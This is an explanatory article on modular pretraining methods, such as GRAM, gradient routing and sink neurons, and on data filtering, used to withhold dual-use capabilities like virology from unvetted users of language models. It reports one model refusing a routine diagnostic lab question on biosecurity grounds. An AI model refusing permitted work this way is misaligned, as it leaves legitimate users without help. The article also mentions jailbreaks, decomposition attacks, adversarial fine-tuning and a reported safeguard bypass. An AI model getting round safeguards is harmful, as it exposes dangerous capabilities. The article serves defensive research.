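# Modular pretraining as a way to withhold capabilities from some users of a language model

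## Why a developer might give different users different capabilities

Modular pretraining is a way of training a large language model so that what it learns from restricted material, such as research papers on viruses, collects in a part of the network that the developer can switch off. One training run then produces a full version of the model for users the developer has vetted and reduced versions for everyone else. The central work on the subject, from the company AE Studio and the AI developer Anthropic, is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which trained such models with up to 5 billion parameters. The method is still experimental, and Anthropic has not used it in any model it sells.

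A laboratory that develops vaccines might use a commercial language model to read the literature and plan experiments. The laboratory has a biosafety certificate, named staff and an institutional address. An anonymous user, whom the developer knows only by an email address, can ask the model the same questions. The laboratory should get the model's full capabilities in virology, but it has no obvious need for the model's skill at breaking into computer networks. The anonymous user should get a model that is just as good at correspondence, programming and school biology, but poor at advanced virology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the aim as balancing three goals: limiting access to dangerous capabilities as precisely as possible, keeping them available to trusted users, and doing both without making the model worse at anything else.

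Virology is a dual-use capability, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, told The Irish Times, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), that the information behind a bioweapon is also behind an antidote or a vaccine. A developer therefore often cannot sort requests by their content. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does somebody who wants a virus to escape those antibodies. A system given only the text must either refuse some legitimate users (over-refusal) or help some malicious ones (under-refusal). Under-refusal also allows what Wybitul calls decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a plainly harmful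 request into a series of ordinary-looking questions.

Both errors occur in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, lists biological misuse among seven areas of harm. One case, which Tom's Guide described in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, involved a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal. The project would have modified the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades the immune system, which can be legitimate research. Anthropic could not tell what the scientist intended. It closed the accounts because the research was sensitive and the users had also tried to hide their location and the purpose of their work.

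A model can also make the opposite error and refuse a legitimate user. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's post on bede.im, reports how several models responded to a colleague's question about a routine laboratory technique. The technique uses saponin to break open the human cells in a patient's sample, then an enzyme to digest their DNA, so that any microbe's DNA stands out. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, but the older Claude Opus 5 answered, as did four models whose weights anyone can download. One prompt can't establish a refusal rate, but in this case someone doing diagnostics was refused information that other models provided.

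### Where a language model holds what it has learned

What training does helps explain why current safeguards don't solve this problem. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (or parameters), the numbers it uses in the multiplications and additions that turn input into output. One of the models Roland and colleagues studied most closely has about 800 million weights, and commercial models have far more.

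Training starts from random weights. At each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text and measures its loss on next-token prediction. This loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The 800-million-parameter model trained for more than 20,000 steps on about 16 billion tokens.

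Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for example from a name to a pronoun that refers to it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It expands the list of numbers at that position into a longer list of intermediate values, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and compresses the result again. The 800-million-parameter model has 24 layers, each of which expands 1,600 numbers into 6,400 neurons, which works out to about 490 million weights in the MLPs. Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds its removable parts to these layers.

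In ordinary training, every batch can change every weight. Training on a paper about the herpes virus adjusts the same weights as training on a page about gardening, and the procedure doesn't reserve any weights for virology. The resulting model can answer questions about viruses, but the developer doesn't know which weights are responsible.

### Safeguards that leave the knowledge in place

Developers mostly deal with dangerous requests after pretraining. In refusal training, they train the model further to refuse certain kinds of request. They also use classifiers, which are separate programs that block user inputs or model outputs that look dangerous. Roland and colleagues, in the blog post that accompanies their paper, describe both as behavioural layers on top of knowledge that the model still has. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the layer, therefore gives a user the whole capability.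 Wybitul also points out that a developer who wants fast responses may use a classifier less capable than the model it guards, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

A developer can treat a laboratory and an anonymous user differently without changing the model's weights. Wybitul's own proposal could run on classifiers. The system would detect that an answer falls into a sensitive category, check whether the user has the credentials for it, and otherwise refuse. The credentials might be an identity check for moderately risky material and a biosafety certificate for the most dangerous. Wybitul estimates that even if every question related to pathogens required verification, the extra step would affect only 0.85% of queries. Classifiers are also quick to install and revise because they work independently of the model, whereas a developer must decide what goes into the weights before an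 expensive training run. Verified identity can thus supply the context that the text of a question lacks, but it offers no protection against a user who fails the check and then jailbreaks the model, and the case for changing the weights rests on that risk.

Developers also restrict access to entire models. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run programmes that vet users for advanced capabilities. However, granting access by whole model or whole account bundles capabilities together. A laboratory that qualifies for the strongest model because of its vaccine research also receives that model's ability to attack computer systems. A user who doesn't qualify gets a weaker model for everything, including translation and tax questions.

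A dispute about one safeguard can make a whole model unavailable, as happened in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. Officials worried that users could get past the protections against cyberattacks and bioweapons, according to a reporter interviewed in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Anthropic's chief executive argued that the bypass was narrow, but the Commerce Department barred the company from distributing Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5, to foreign nationals, as Fortune reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic then withdrew both models from all users to be sure of complying, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Removable capabilities might not have satisfied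 the government, whose order covered the models as a whole. But the company had no version of either model to offer that lacked only the disputed abilities.

### Capability profiles and the price of the ideal

In computer security, the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, is that a user or program should have only the permissions its task requires. An administrator can easily apply this rule to files because they are separate. Roland and colleagues apply it to a model's capabilities, so they need a way to specify which users get which capabilities.

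A deployment's capability profile is the set of capabilities it should have. The training text is divided into a large body of general core data, which every profile includes, and several smaller sets of auxiliary data, each labelled and corresponding to one restricted capability. In the main experiments, the core data is web text, code and general scientific papers. The four auxiliary sets cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a specialised or proprietary codebase. A profile's retain set is the auxiliary data it includes, and its forget set is the auxiliary data it leaves out. The vaccine laboratory's retain set is virology, and its forget set is the other three. The anonymous user's retain set is empty, so all four are in the forget set. The word "forget" is a little misleading, since a model may lack a capability because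 it never learned it.

Roland and colleagues compare other approaches against an ideal in which the developer trains a separate model from scratch for each user profile and leaves the forget set out of its training data, a practice known as data filtering. The anonymous user's model would never have learned the withheld material, so a jailbreak could not extract it, at least if the labels are right and the core data do not also teach it.

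Training a separate model for each profile is expensive. *N* profiles need *N* training runs, and the number of possible profiles doubles with each restricted domain, because each domain can be on or off independently of the others. Four domains give 2⁴, or 16, profiles, and ten give 1,024. A developer need not offer every combination. Roland and colleagues compared five in their experiments: the core alone, and the core with each of the four domains in turn. But even five runs multiply the largest single expense of building a frontier model by five, and the developer must then keep five models in service, some of which will have few users. Wybitul expected that providers might need dozens of variants, and judged the approach robust against attack but impractical. Roland and colleagues set out to produce all the profiles with the computing budget of one ordinary run.

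### The compute ratio

Whether a method that uses less computation comes close to the ideal depends on how one measures a capability. The obvious measure is loss on unseen text, since a model that has lost its knowledge of virology should predict virology papers badly. But raw differences in loss are hard to interpret, because loss falls fast at the start of training and very slowly towards the end. The last small improvement may have taken as much computation as everything before it.

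Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into amounts of training. They take a baseline, an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on all the data, and record its loss on each dataset about a hundred times during its run. Through these points they fit a curve *L*(*s*), which gives the baseline's loss after *s* training steps. Inverting the curve turns any loss into a number of steps. For a model *M* and a dataset *D*, with *B* as the finished baseline and ℓ as the loss, the compute ratio is

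CR(*M*, *D*) = *L*⁻¹(ℓ(*M*, *D*)) / *L*⁻¹(ℓ(*B*, *D*))

The ratio is the fraction of the baseline's training at which the baseline was as good as the model being tested. A model with a ratio of 1 is as good as the finished baseline, and one with a ratio of 0.5 is as good as the baseline was halfway through training. The fitted curve has the form *L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α), where *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants estimated for each dataset. The curve has no lower limit other than zero, so the formula can give a ratio above 1 to a model that does better than the baseline.

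Suppose α is 0.1 and *s*₀ is zero, so that loss falls as the number of steps to the power −0.1. The baseline finishes with a loss of 2.500, and a second model finishes with 2.575, which is 3% higher. The baseline reached 2.575 after about 74% of its steps, because 1.03 to the power −10 is about 0.74. A model with 3% higher loss therefore scores as though it had missed about the last quarter of its training. The table gives other values, along with those for a curve that falls half as steeply.

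| Loss above the finished baseline | Compute ratio if α = 0.1 | Compute ratio if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Small gaps in loss therefore look large when expressed as a compute ratio, especially when the curve is flat. With α at 0.1, a compute ratio of 0.6 on a removed domain means that the loss is about 5% higher, not that 40% of the capability is gone. That increase could still matter, because most tokens in a virology paper are ordinary English, which any model predicts well, and a small rise in average loss can hide a large rise on the technical terms. The ratio does not measure how much capability a would-be misuser has lost.

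Roland and colleagues report three versions of the ratio. Core performance is the ratio on general data, retain performance is the average over the domains left on, and forget performance is the average over the domains switched off. A perfect method would score at least 1 on the first two and 0 on the last. No real method reaches 0 on forget performance, because a model that has never seen a virology paper still knows English grammar and some general biology, and these alone place it partway along the baseline's curve.

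Each model is also compared with a baseline of its own size, so ratios from small and large models do not measure ability on a common scale. As models grow, the ratio for a removed domain can fall even while their predictions in that domain improve in absolute terms. Roland and colleagues report this in their own experiments, where larger models were still better at the forgotten capabilities than smaller ones.

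## How a capability is kept in weights that can be removed

Researchers can't tell from ordinary training which weights hold a model's knowledge of virology, so several groups have set some weights aside for it before training starts. Their designs differ in which weights run when the model processes restricted text and which weights the training program then updates. Most of the designs address a fault in an earlier one.

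### One expert for each domain

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced the MLP in each transformer layer with several MLPs of equal size, called experts, one for each domain of the training text. A medical paper, for example, runs through the medical experts. All domains share the rest of the network, including the attention weights. The developer can remove medicine by disabling its experts. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes what remains as an approximation of a model that never trained on the domain.

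DEMix works badly when one domain is much smaller than the others. In Roland and colleagues' main experiments, virology made up 0.25% of the training text. An expert trained on so little text would also have to learn ordinary English from it, because the general expert is off whenever the model processes a virology paper. Roland and colleagues attribute DEMix's very weak results in their tests on children's stories to this lack of a shared core. Unlabelled text is also a problem. Only one expert per layer runs on a given text during training, so an unlabelled virology paper trains the general expert instead of the virology expert.

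### Routing gradients through a shared network

Cloud and colleagues, who worked in the MATS research training programme, let the whole network run on every text and restricted only the learning. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, called backpropagation, in which the program works back from the loss to a gradient for every intermediate value and every weight. An intermediate value *v* affects the loss through the later values *u* that depend on it, so its gradient is a sum over them. Gradient routing multiplies each term of that sum by a factor α:

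*g*(*v*) = Σ α(*v*, *u*) · *g*(*u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*

Here *g*(*v*) is the gradient of the loss at *v*, and ∂*u*/∂*v* is the rate at which *u* changes with *v*. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 cuts one connection in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. The developer chooses the α values according to the data's labels, so that text with different labels updates different regions of the network.

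The code replaces a layer's output *a* with *m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*a*), where stop() passes a number forward but blocks its gradient. The two terms add up to *a*, so the prediction doesn't change, but the gradient that flows back through *a* is multiplied by *m*, which is usually 1 or 0.

In a small experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. To check the separation, they trained a second decoder on the half meant for 5 to 9. It could reconstruct those digits, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur every time. Leaving digits out of the training data would not have achieved this, because a network trained on only five of the digits still compresses the other five quite well. The separation also depended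 partly on a penalty on large values in the compressed code, which pushed each half to specialise.

For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure they call expand, route, ablate. They first tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that contained the words "forest", "tree" or "woodland" or their plurals, about a fifth of the data.

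1. Expand. The developer adds neurons with random starting weights to chosen layers.
2. Route. The model trains from scratch on all the stories. On selected tokens in the forget stories, the training program lowers the learning rate of the original neurons in the chosen layers, sometimes below zero, which pushes those neurons away from predicting the token. The added neurons learn at the normal rate. Other stories update everything, including the added neurons.
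3. Ablate. The developer deletes the added neurons, which is what ablation means here, and then fine-tunes the model for a few steps on the retain set.

The fine-tuning at the end is necessary because deletion damages the whole model, as a second test on a 700-million-parameter model shows. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens related to virology, including "herpes" and "vaccine" but also "cell" and "DNA", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. When they deleted these neurons, loss rose by 1.69 on a set of biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web text, so at that point the deletion had harmed general ability more than the target. They then fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps and briefly retrained it on two of the biology papers to test whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, loss was only 0.03 above its level before the deletion on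 web text, but still 0.18 above it on the biology papers.

The damage probably occurred because those neurons had processed web text throughout training, so the rest of the network came to depend on them. For a developer who wants to remove virology permanently, 32 steps of repair take very little compute. Access control is harder because the repair changes the shared weights. A developer with five capability profiles would need five repairs and would have to store and serve five different models.

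Cloud and colleagues also found the method sensitive to which data they routed, which region they routed it to, and how strongly they masked. They chose which tokens to route without regard to context, so "cell" was treated the same in a virology paper as in a story about a prison.

### Masking weights instead of activations

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed both what the mask covers and what the model does with general text. They call their version selective gradient masking (SGTM).

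Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, the intermediate values that neurons produce. In an MLP, one set of weights leads into each neuron and another set, the down-projection, leads out of it. Masking the gradient at a neuron protects the incoming weights but not the outgoing ones, because the gradient for an outgoing weight is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient at the weight's far end. Restricted text can therefore still alter the general part of the network. Masking also distorts the updates of weights in earlier layers that the developer wanted to train, because gradients normally pass back through the masked neurons to reach those layers.

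SGTM avoids both problems by computing every gradient as in ordinary training and only then setting some of them to zero. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserve a few MLP neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) for the forget domain. When a batch is labelled as forget data, SGTM zeroes the gradients of all other weights just before the update, so the batch changes only the reserved weights.

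The program switches off the reserved weights during the forward pass on text labelled as general, so the model learns to predict without them. This addresses the damage from deletion that Cloud and colleagues had to repair. Unlabelled text runs through the whole network and updates all of it.

The reserved part can be small. To test removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. They made an exception for the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and let both languages update it because many Spanish tokens never occur in English. A second model, trained on English Wikipedia with biology as the subject to be removed, needed about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

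SGTM is still best suited to permanent removal. It reserves one region for one forget domain, and labelled general text never runs with that region switched on. A developer who wants to sell both the full and reduced models needs good general performance with the region on and with it off.

### Keeping the data apart

In all these designs, one organisation holds the restricted text. A hospital or publisher may be willing to contribute to a model but not to hand over its documents. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets each owner train an expert on its own data, starting from the same public model so that the experts will fit together later. The experts are then joined into one network without further training on the combined data, and the operator can leave any of them out at inference, when the model answers users.

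Each owner's text changes only the weights in that owner's expert, so the data stays completely separate. But no expert learns from another owner's data during training. An AI developer that already holds all the text has less reason to accept this drawback.

### GRAM's core and modules

GRAM returns to a single training run over all the data. In Roland and colleagues' own account, it builds on DEMix, gradient routing and SGTM. It keeps one module per domain, as in DEMix, but adds them to a large core MLP that always runs. The modules are small MLPs, one in every layer for each domain. If *h* is the list of numbers entering the MLP part of a layer, the output is

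output = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

*E*₁ is the core MLP, *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is active and 0 otherwise. An inactive module contributes nothing, so the program doesn't need to run it.

Roland and colleagues' conference abstract calls GRAM a gradient-routed mixture of experts, which could mislead a reader who knows the usual meaning of "mixture of experts". In most such models, a small trained component called a router picks the experts for each token. GRAM has no router. The label on the data determines which module runs during training, and the developer decides which modules run afterwards.

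In the 800-million-parameter model, the core MLP has 6,400 neurons per layer, the same as an ordinary model of that size, and each of the four modules adds 640. Each module holds about 49 million weights across the 24 layers. The four modules add nearly 200 million weights in total, so the developer stores a model about a quarter larger. For the smaller experiments on children's stories, Roland and colleagues shrank the core from 2,048 neurons to 1,856 and gave each module 192, so that the core and one module together have as many neurons as the ordinary model.

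Training updates the weights in separate groups. One group contains the core MLP and the other weights that all text shares, including the attention weights and embeddings. Each domain's module is its own group. Every group has its own optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, uses running averages of past gradients, so it can change a weight even when that weight's gradient on the current batch is zero. With separate optimisers, the program can skip a group's update and leave its weights unchanged.

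Three settings control the training:

- Auxiliary spread, p_as, is the probability that a batch of restricted text updates the core group as well as its own module.
- Core robustness, p_cr, is the probability that a batch of general text runs with one randomly chosen module switched on.
- The auxiliary factor, p_af, sets how often batches from a restricted domain appear, relative to the domain's share of the data. At 3, they appear three times as often, and the program drops some general text to keep the total computation the same.

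### A virology batch and a web-text batch

The 800-million-parameter model used a p_as of 0.5 and a p_cr of 0.2. Its p_af was 4 for Lisp code and 3 for the other domains.

Suppose a batch of virology papers contains a sentence about how the herpes simplex virus lies dormant, which begins "HSV-1 latency is characterized by expression of one viral RNA". In each layer, the program feeds the 1,600 numbers at each position to both the core MLP and the virology module, and adds the two results. It doesn't run the modules for cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp.

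Once the program has the gradients, it randomly chooses, with equal odds, whether to update only the virology module or the core group as well. If it updates only the module, anything the model learns about herpes from that batch is stored there. Otherwise, some of that knowledge can end up in the attention weights, the embeddings or the core MLP.

Now suppose the next batch is web text and includes a page on pruning roses. Four times out of five, the program runs the core alone, as it would for an anonymous user, and updates only the core group. One time in five, it also switches on a module, chosen without regard to the page's content, and updates it together with the core. This is meant to ensure that a user with, for example, the nuclear physics module still gets good answers about roses. Otherwise, the module would never have processed such a page and could add arbitrary numbers to the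 core's output.

A virology module gets more of its updates from general text than from virology text, because virology text is rare. With these settings, about 0.75% of all batches are virology text, while nearly 5% are general text that happens to switch on the virology module.

The developer can serve the finished model without repairing it. For the vaccine laboratory, the developer sets *m* to 1 for virology and 0 for the other three domains. For the anonymous user, the developer sets all four to 0. The developer can also delete the virology module's weights from any copy of the model that should never have the capability. Roland and colleagues found that turning the module off raised the loss on the herpes sentence mainly on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral", and hardly at all on the ordinary English between them. They picked the sentence to illustrate this effect, so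 it doesn't show how often the effect occurs.

The switch can also take values between 0 and 1, which multiply the module's output. As Roland and colleagues gradually raised the value from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on the module's domain climbed steadily, reaching about 0.98 for virology, while core performance stayed level near 1. A developer could in principle use this to grant partial access to a domain, although loss alone doesn't show which questions a user could answer with the virology module set to 0.5.

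### What the settings trade

Roland and colleagues varied p_as and p_cr on the children's stories with a 26-million-parameter model. The restricted domains were four story topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. The table gives the compute ratios at the two ends of each range. Elicited forget performance is the forget ratio after an adversary has fine-tuned the model on a sample of the removed domain.

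| Setting | Core | Retain | Forget | Elicited forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_as = 0 (p_cr fixed at 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| p_as = 1 (p_cr fixed at 0.5) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| p_cr = 0 (p_as fixed at 0.3) | 0.98 with modules off, 0.87 with one on | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| p_cr = 1 (p_as fixed at 0.3) | 0.79 with modules off | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Raising p_as increases every number, including the two that the developer wants to keep low. When restricted stories can update the core, the core becomes a better model of stories in general, so the model improves on topics that are left on. It also improves on topics that are switched off, because some of what it learned about them is now in weights that can't be removed. The forget ratio rises by 0.20, more than the 0.16 rise in the retain ratio. Strict separation also makes the model less capable for legitimate users,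 since at a p_as of 0 even a topic that is left on reaches only 0.88.

The effect of p_cr is less regular. When p_cr is 0, the core performs best alone and noticeably worse with a module on, for the reason given in the rose page example. Between 0.4 and 0.8, performance is about 0.93 in both conditions. At 1, general text always runs with some module on, so the core comes to depend on that, and performance with all modules off drops to 0.79. This resembles the damage that Cloud and colleagues saw when they deleted neurons that had been on throughout training. Raising p_cr also lowers the retain ratio, because more of each module's updates come from general text and the module specialises less.

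Roland and colleagues recommend a p_as between 0.3 and 0.5 and a p_cr between 0.2 and 0.5, based on small models trained on simple stories. For real scientific text, they report results at particular settings but no comparable sweep, so a developer with a much larger model would probably have to search for good values again.

The researchers chose high p_af values for the 800-million-parameter model to make up for a weakness in how their training code combined batches, which had held back the modules. With that fixed, they expect a p_af of 1 to be enough.

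### How complete the separation is

The main text of Anthropic's public summary describes a stricter version of GRAM than the experiments used. According to the summary, when the model is trained on virology text, the general-purpose weights are "temporarily frozen" and only the virology module can learn from it. With a p_as of 0.5, the general-purpose weights were frozen for about half the virology batches. The researchers' blog post describes the experiments more closely, saying that the general weights are updated less often than the module and are sometimes frozen entirely.

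Accounting for p_af makes the difference larger. Virology batches appeared three times as often as the domain's share of the data, and half of them updated the core group. The core group therefore trained on about one and a half times as many virology batches as the general weights of an ordinary model would have. Yet with the virology module off, the model performed about as badly on virology as one that had never seen the papers. Keeping virology data away from the general weights therefore can't explain the result.

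The sweep on stories also supports this. At a p_as of 1, the program never freezes the core, yet a removed topic scores 0.89 rather than 1. A small part of that gap arises because the model is slightly weaker overall, with core performance of 0.97 in the same runs. The rest suggests that when a module is active during training, some learning happens there instead of in the core. Freezing the core on every restricted batch lowers the removed topic's score further, to 0.69.

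### Sink neurons for millions of sources

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, built a method on this effect alone, without ever freezing the shared weights. Unlike Roland and colleagues, they wanted developers to be able to remove individual documents from a trained model, for example when a publisher demands the removal of an article or a person asks for the removal of private information. A developer can't know in advance which of millions of documents it will be asked to remove, and giving every document its own expert would make the model impossibly large.

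The models, called NULLs, divide the MLP neurons in each layer into a shared backbone, which runs on all text, and a pool of "sink" neurons. Each source of text, such as one article, uses a small selection of the sinks. A pseudo-random number generator picks them based on the source's identifier. The same identifier always produces the same selection, so nobody has to store a list of which source uses which neurons. In the main experiment, on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks.

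Two articles chosen at random would share only one or two of their 100 sinks, on average. But there are so many articles that each sink neuron is used for about 75,000 of them, so only the combination of sinks is unique to an article.

Training on an article updates both the backbone and the article's sinks, so the separation between them has to develop during training. Suppose only one article mentions a particular bridge's opening date. Each time the model trains on that article, the update pushes the backbone towards learning the date, but millions of other articles then push the same weights in other directions. The article's sinks get the same push with far less interference, because each sink is active for only one article in eighty, so they learn the date first. Once the model predicts the date correctly, little error is left for the backbone to learn from, and any trace of the date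 there fades. A fact that many articles repeat is reinforced in the backbone and stays there.

Ghosal and colleagues had introduced this mechanism a year earlier as memorization sinks. Their sinks collected memorised text in general, and the developer could not tell which sinks held text from which source. Tying the selection of sinks to an identifier lets the operator remove each source separately. To make the model forget an article, the operator activates the sinks of the most similar article instead of the article's own. The operator can also permanently set the article's sink neurons to zero, although other articles use some of the same neurons.

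Giving each article more sinks lets them hold more knowledge. In experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia, Ghosal and colleagues compared the probability a model gives to a correct answer with the probability it gives to plausible wrong ones. For facts found in a single article, the ratio between the two rose from about 1 to 5.8 when they increased the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250. The number of sinks per article had no consistent effect on how much the model still knew with the sinks off. Shrinking the pool so that articles shared more sinks let a little of the knowledge leak into the backbone.

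How well this works for access control depends largely on what counts as a source. If every virology paper is its own source, techniques described in hundreds of papers end up in the backbone, where they stay available to everyone. That suits a copyright request but defeats the purpose of withholding virology. Treating all virology papers as one source would come closer to GRAM. Ghosal and colleagues tested something similar. They sorted web text into 5,000 clusters by topic and treated the Harry Potter books as one more cluster, which they could then switch off as a whole.

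Sinks also have to be selected by source, but a user's question doesn't come with a source identifier. In these experiments, the researchers supplied the right one. With GRAM, it is enough to know what the user is entitled to. Roland and colleagues consider the freezing of shared weights the main difference between the two methods, and adopted it hoping to isolate broad capabilities better.

### Adapters on a model that never saw the restricted text

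A developer can get similar modules with more familiar tools. In this approach, which Roland and colleagues call branched training, the developer first trains a model on the core data alone. Then the developer freezes it and trains a small add-on for each restricted domain, usually a LoRA adapter. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Where the frozen model multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*, the adapted model computes

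*Wx* + *BAx*

*A* and *B* are two much smaller tables, and only they change during the extra training. *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers, where *r* is called the rank, and *B* expands these to the size of the original output. In the 800-million-parameter model, each *W* in the MLPs has about 10 million weights. An adapter of rank 128 adds about 1 million, which gives each domain the same number of extra weights as a GRAM module. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

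If the labels are right, the separation here is stricter than GRAM's, because the core model finishes training before any restricted text appears. Each adapter trains on data from its own domain mixed with core data, a technique called rehearsal, so that the model doesn't get worse at general text while it learns a domain such as virology. In the main comparison, the two were mixed in equal parts.

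The developer can adjust one setting in the mixture, p_ca, the ratio of core to restricted data. On the children's stories, raising it increased core performance from 0.82 to 0.90 and reduced retain performance from 1.06 to 0.90. The forget ratio changed little, staying between 0.69 and 0.74. With GRAM, a developer can accept a little more leakage to get a better virology module, or the reverse. Branched training doesn't allow this trade-off because the restricted data never reach the core.

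GRAM and branched LoRA training differ both in when they train the modules and in how they build them, so a difference in their results could come from either. To separate the two, Roland and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter models in all four combinations: GRAM with its usual small MLPs, GRAM with LoRA-shaped modules, LoRA adapters trained afterwards in the usual way, and small MLPs trained afterwards on a frozen core. All four used the same amount of computation and the same number of extra weights per domain. Over three runs of each, the module's shape made little difference within either training method. Results differed more between modules trained alongside the core and modules added to a finished core.

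## What training without the restricted content achieves, and what it cannot

A developer who switches off GRAM's virology module hopes the remaining model will behave like one trained with virology papers filtered out of its data. If it does, it will also have that model's weaknesses, as Roland and colleagues accept in their blog post. When all the restricted content is labelled, a module can at best match filtering, so its value depends on how well filtering removes the capability.

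AI companies already do some filtering. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI, in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model (one anyone can download), wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune that companies disclose very little about pretraining. Most public evidence on filtering comes from smaller models that researchers trained to test it.

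### How little a filtered model knows

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, aiming to keep them from learning anything that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on related but harmless laboratory techniques and biological processes.

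Both of their filters start with a blocklist. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subjects that WMDP-Bio covers, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage that uses more specialised text. The weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

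The unfiltered baseline answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. The filtered models did worse than the baseline when they had to pick one of four answers listed in the prompt. In a second format, called cloze, the prompt leaves out the options, and the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format. The cloze result is probably the better measure of knowledge, because a model can learn general tricks for choosing among listed options. The researchers saw no decline on tests of common sense, language and academic subjects other than biology.

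Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a much smaller effect at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other only on documents that a classifier had judged free of harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered data came from a larger initial pool, so both models trained on the same number of documents. On WMDP questions, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the margin above the 25% expected from guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered model's scores on science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly.

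The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the gap with confidence. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only slightly above guessing on the subject, which left less knowledge to remove, and Chen and colleagues describe its size only as "medium". The breadth of the filters probably also matters. O'Brien and colleagues discarded nearly a tenth of all documents, including many harmless ones that contained two blocked terms. Chen and colleagues searched specifically for harmful content and chose a threshold that did not noticeably reduce the model's other abilities. At that threshold, the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

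Chen and colleagues also found it hard to predict whether a filter would work. They had no labelled documents, so they had a model answer harmful and harmless questions and tested several classifiers on the answers. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents it catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the forbidden content, did best at 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole training set. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. A filter that used the small model first and Sonnet as a second check slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions. The small model alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the generated ones.

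### The cost to neighbouring subjects

In Anthropic's experiments, an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. Part of the problem is that a document filter can only keep or discard whole documents. If an article about growing lettuce without soil contains one sentence about bacteria in food, the filter has to discard the whole article or let the sentence through.

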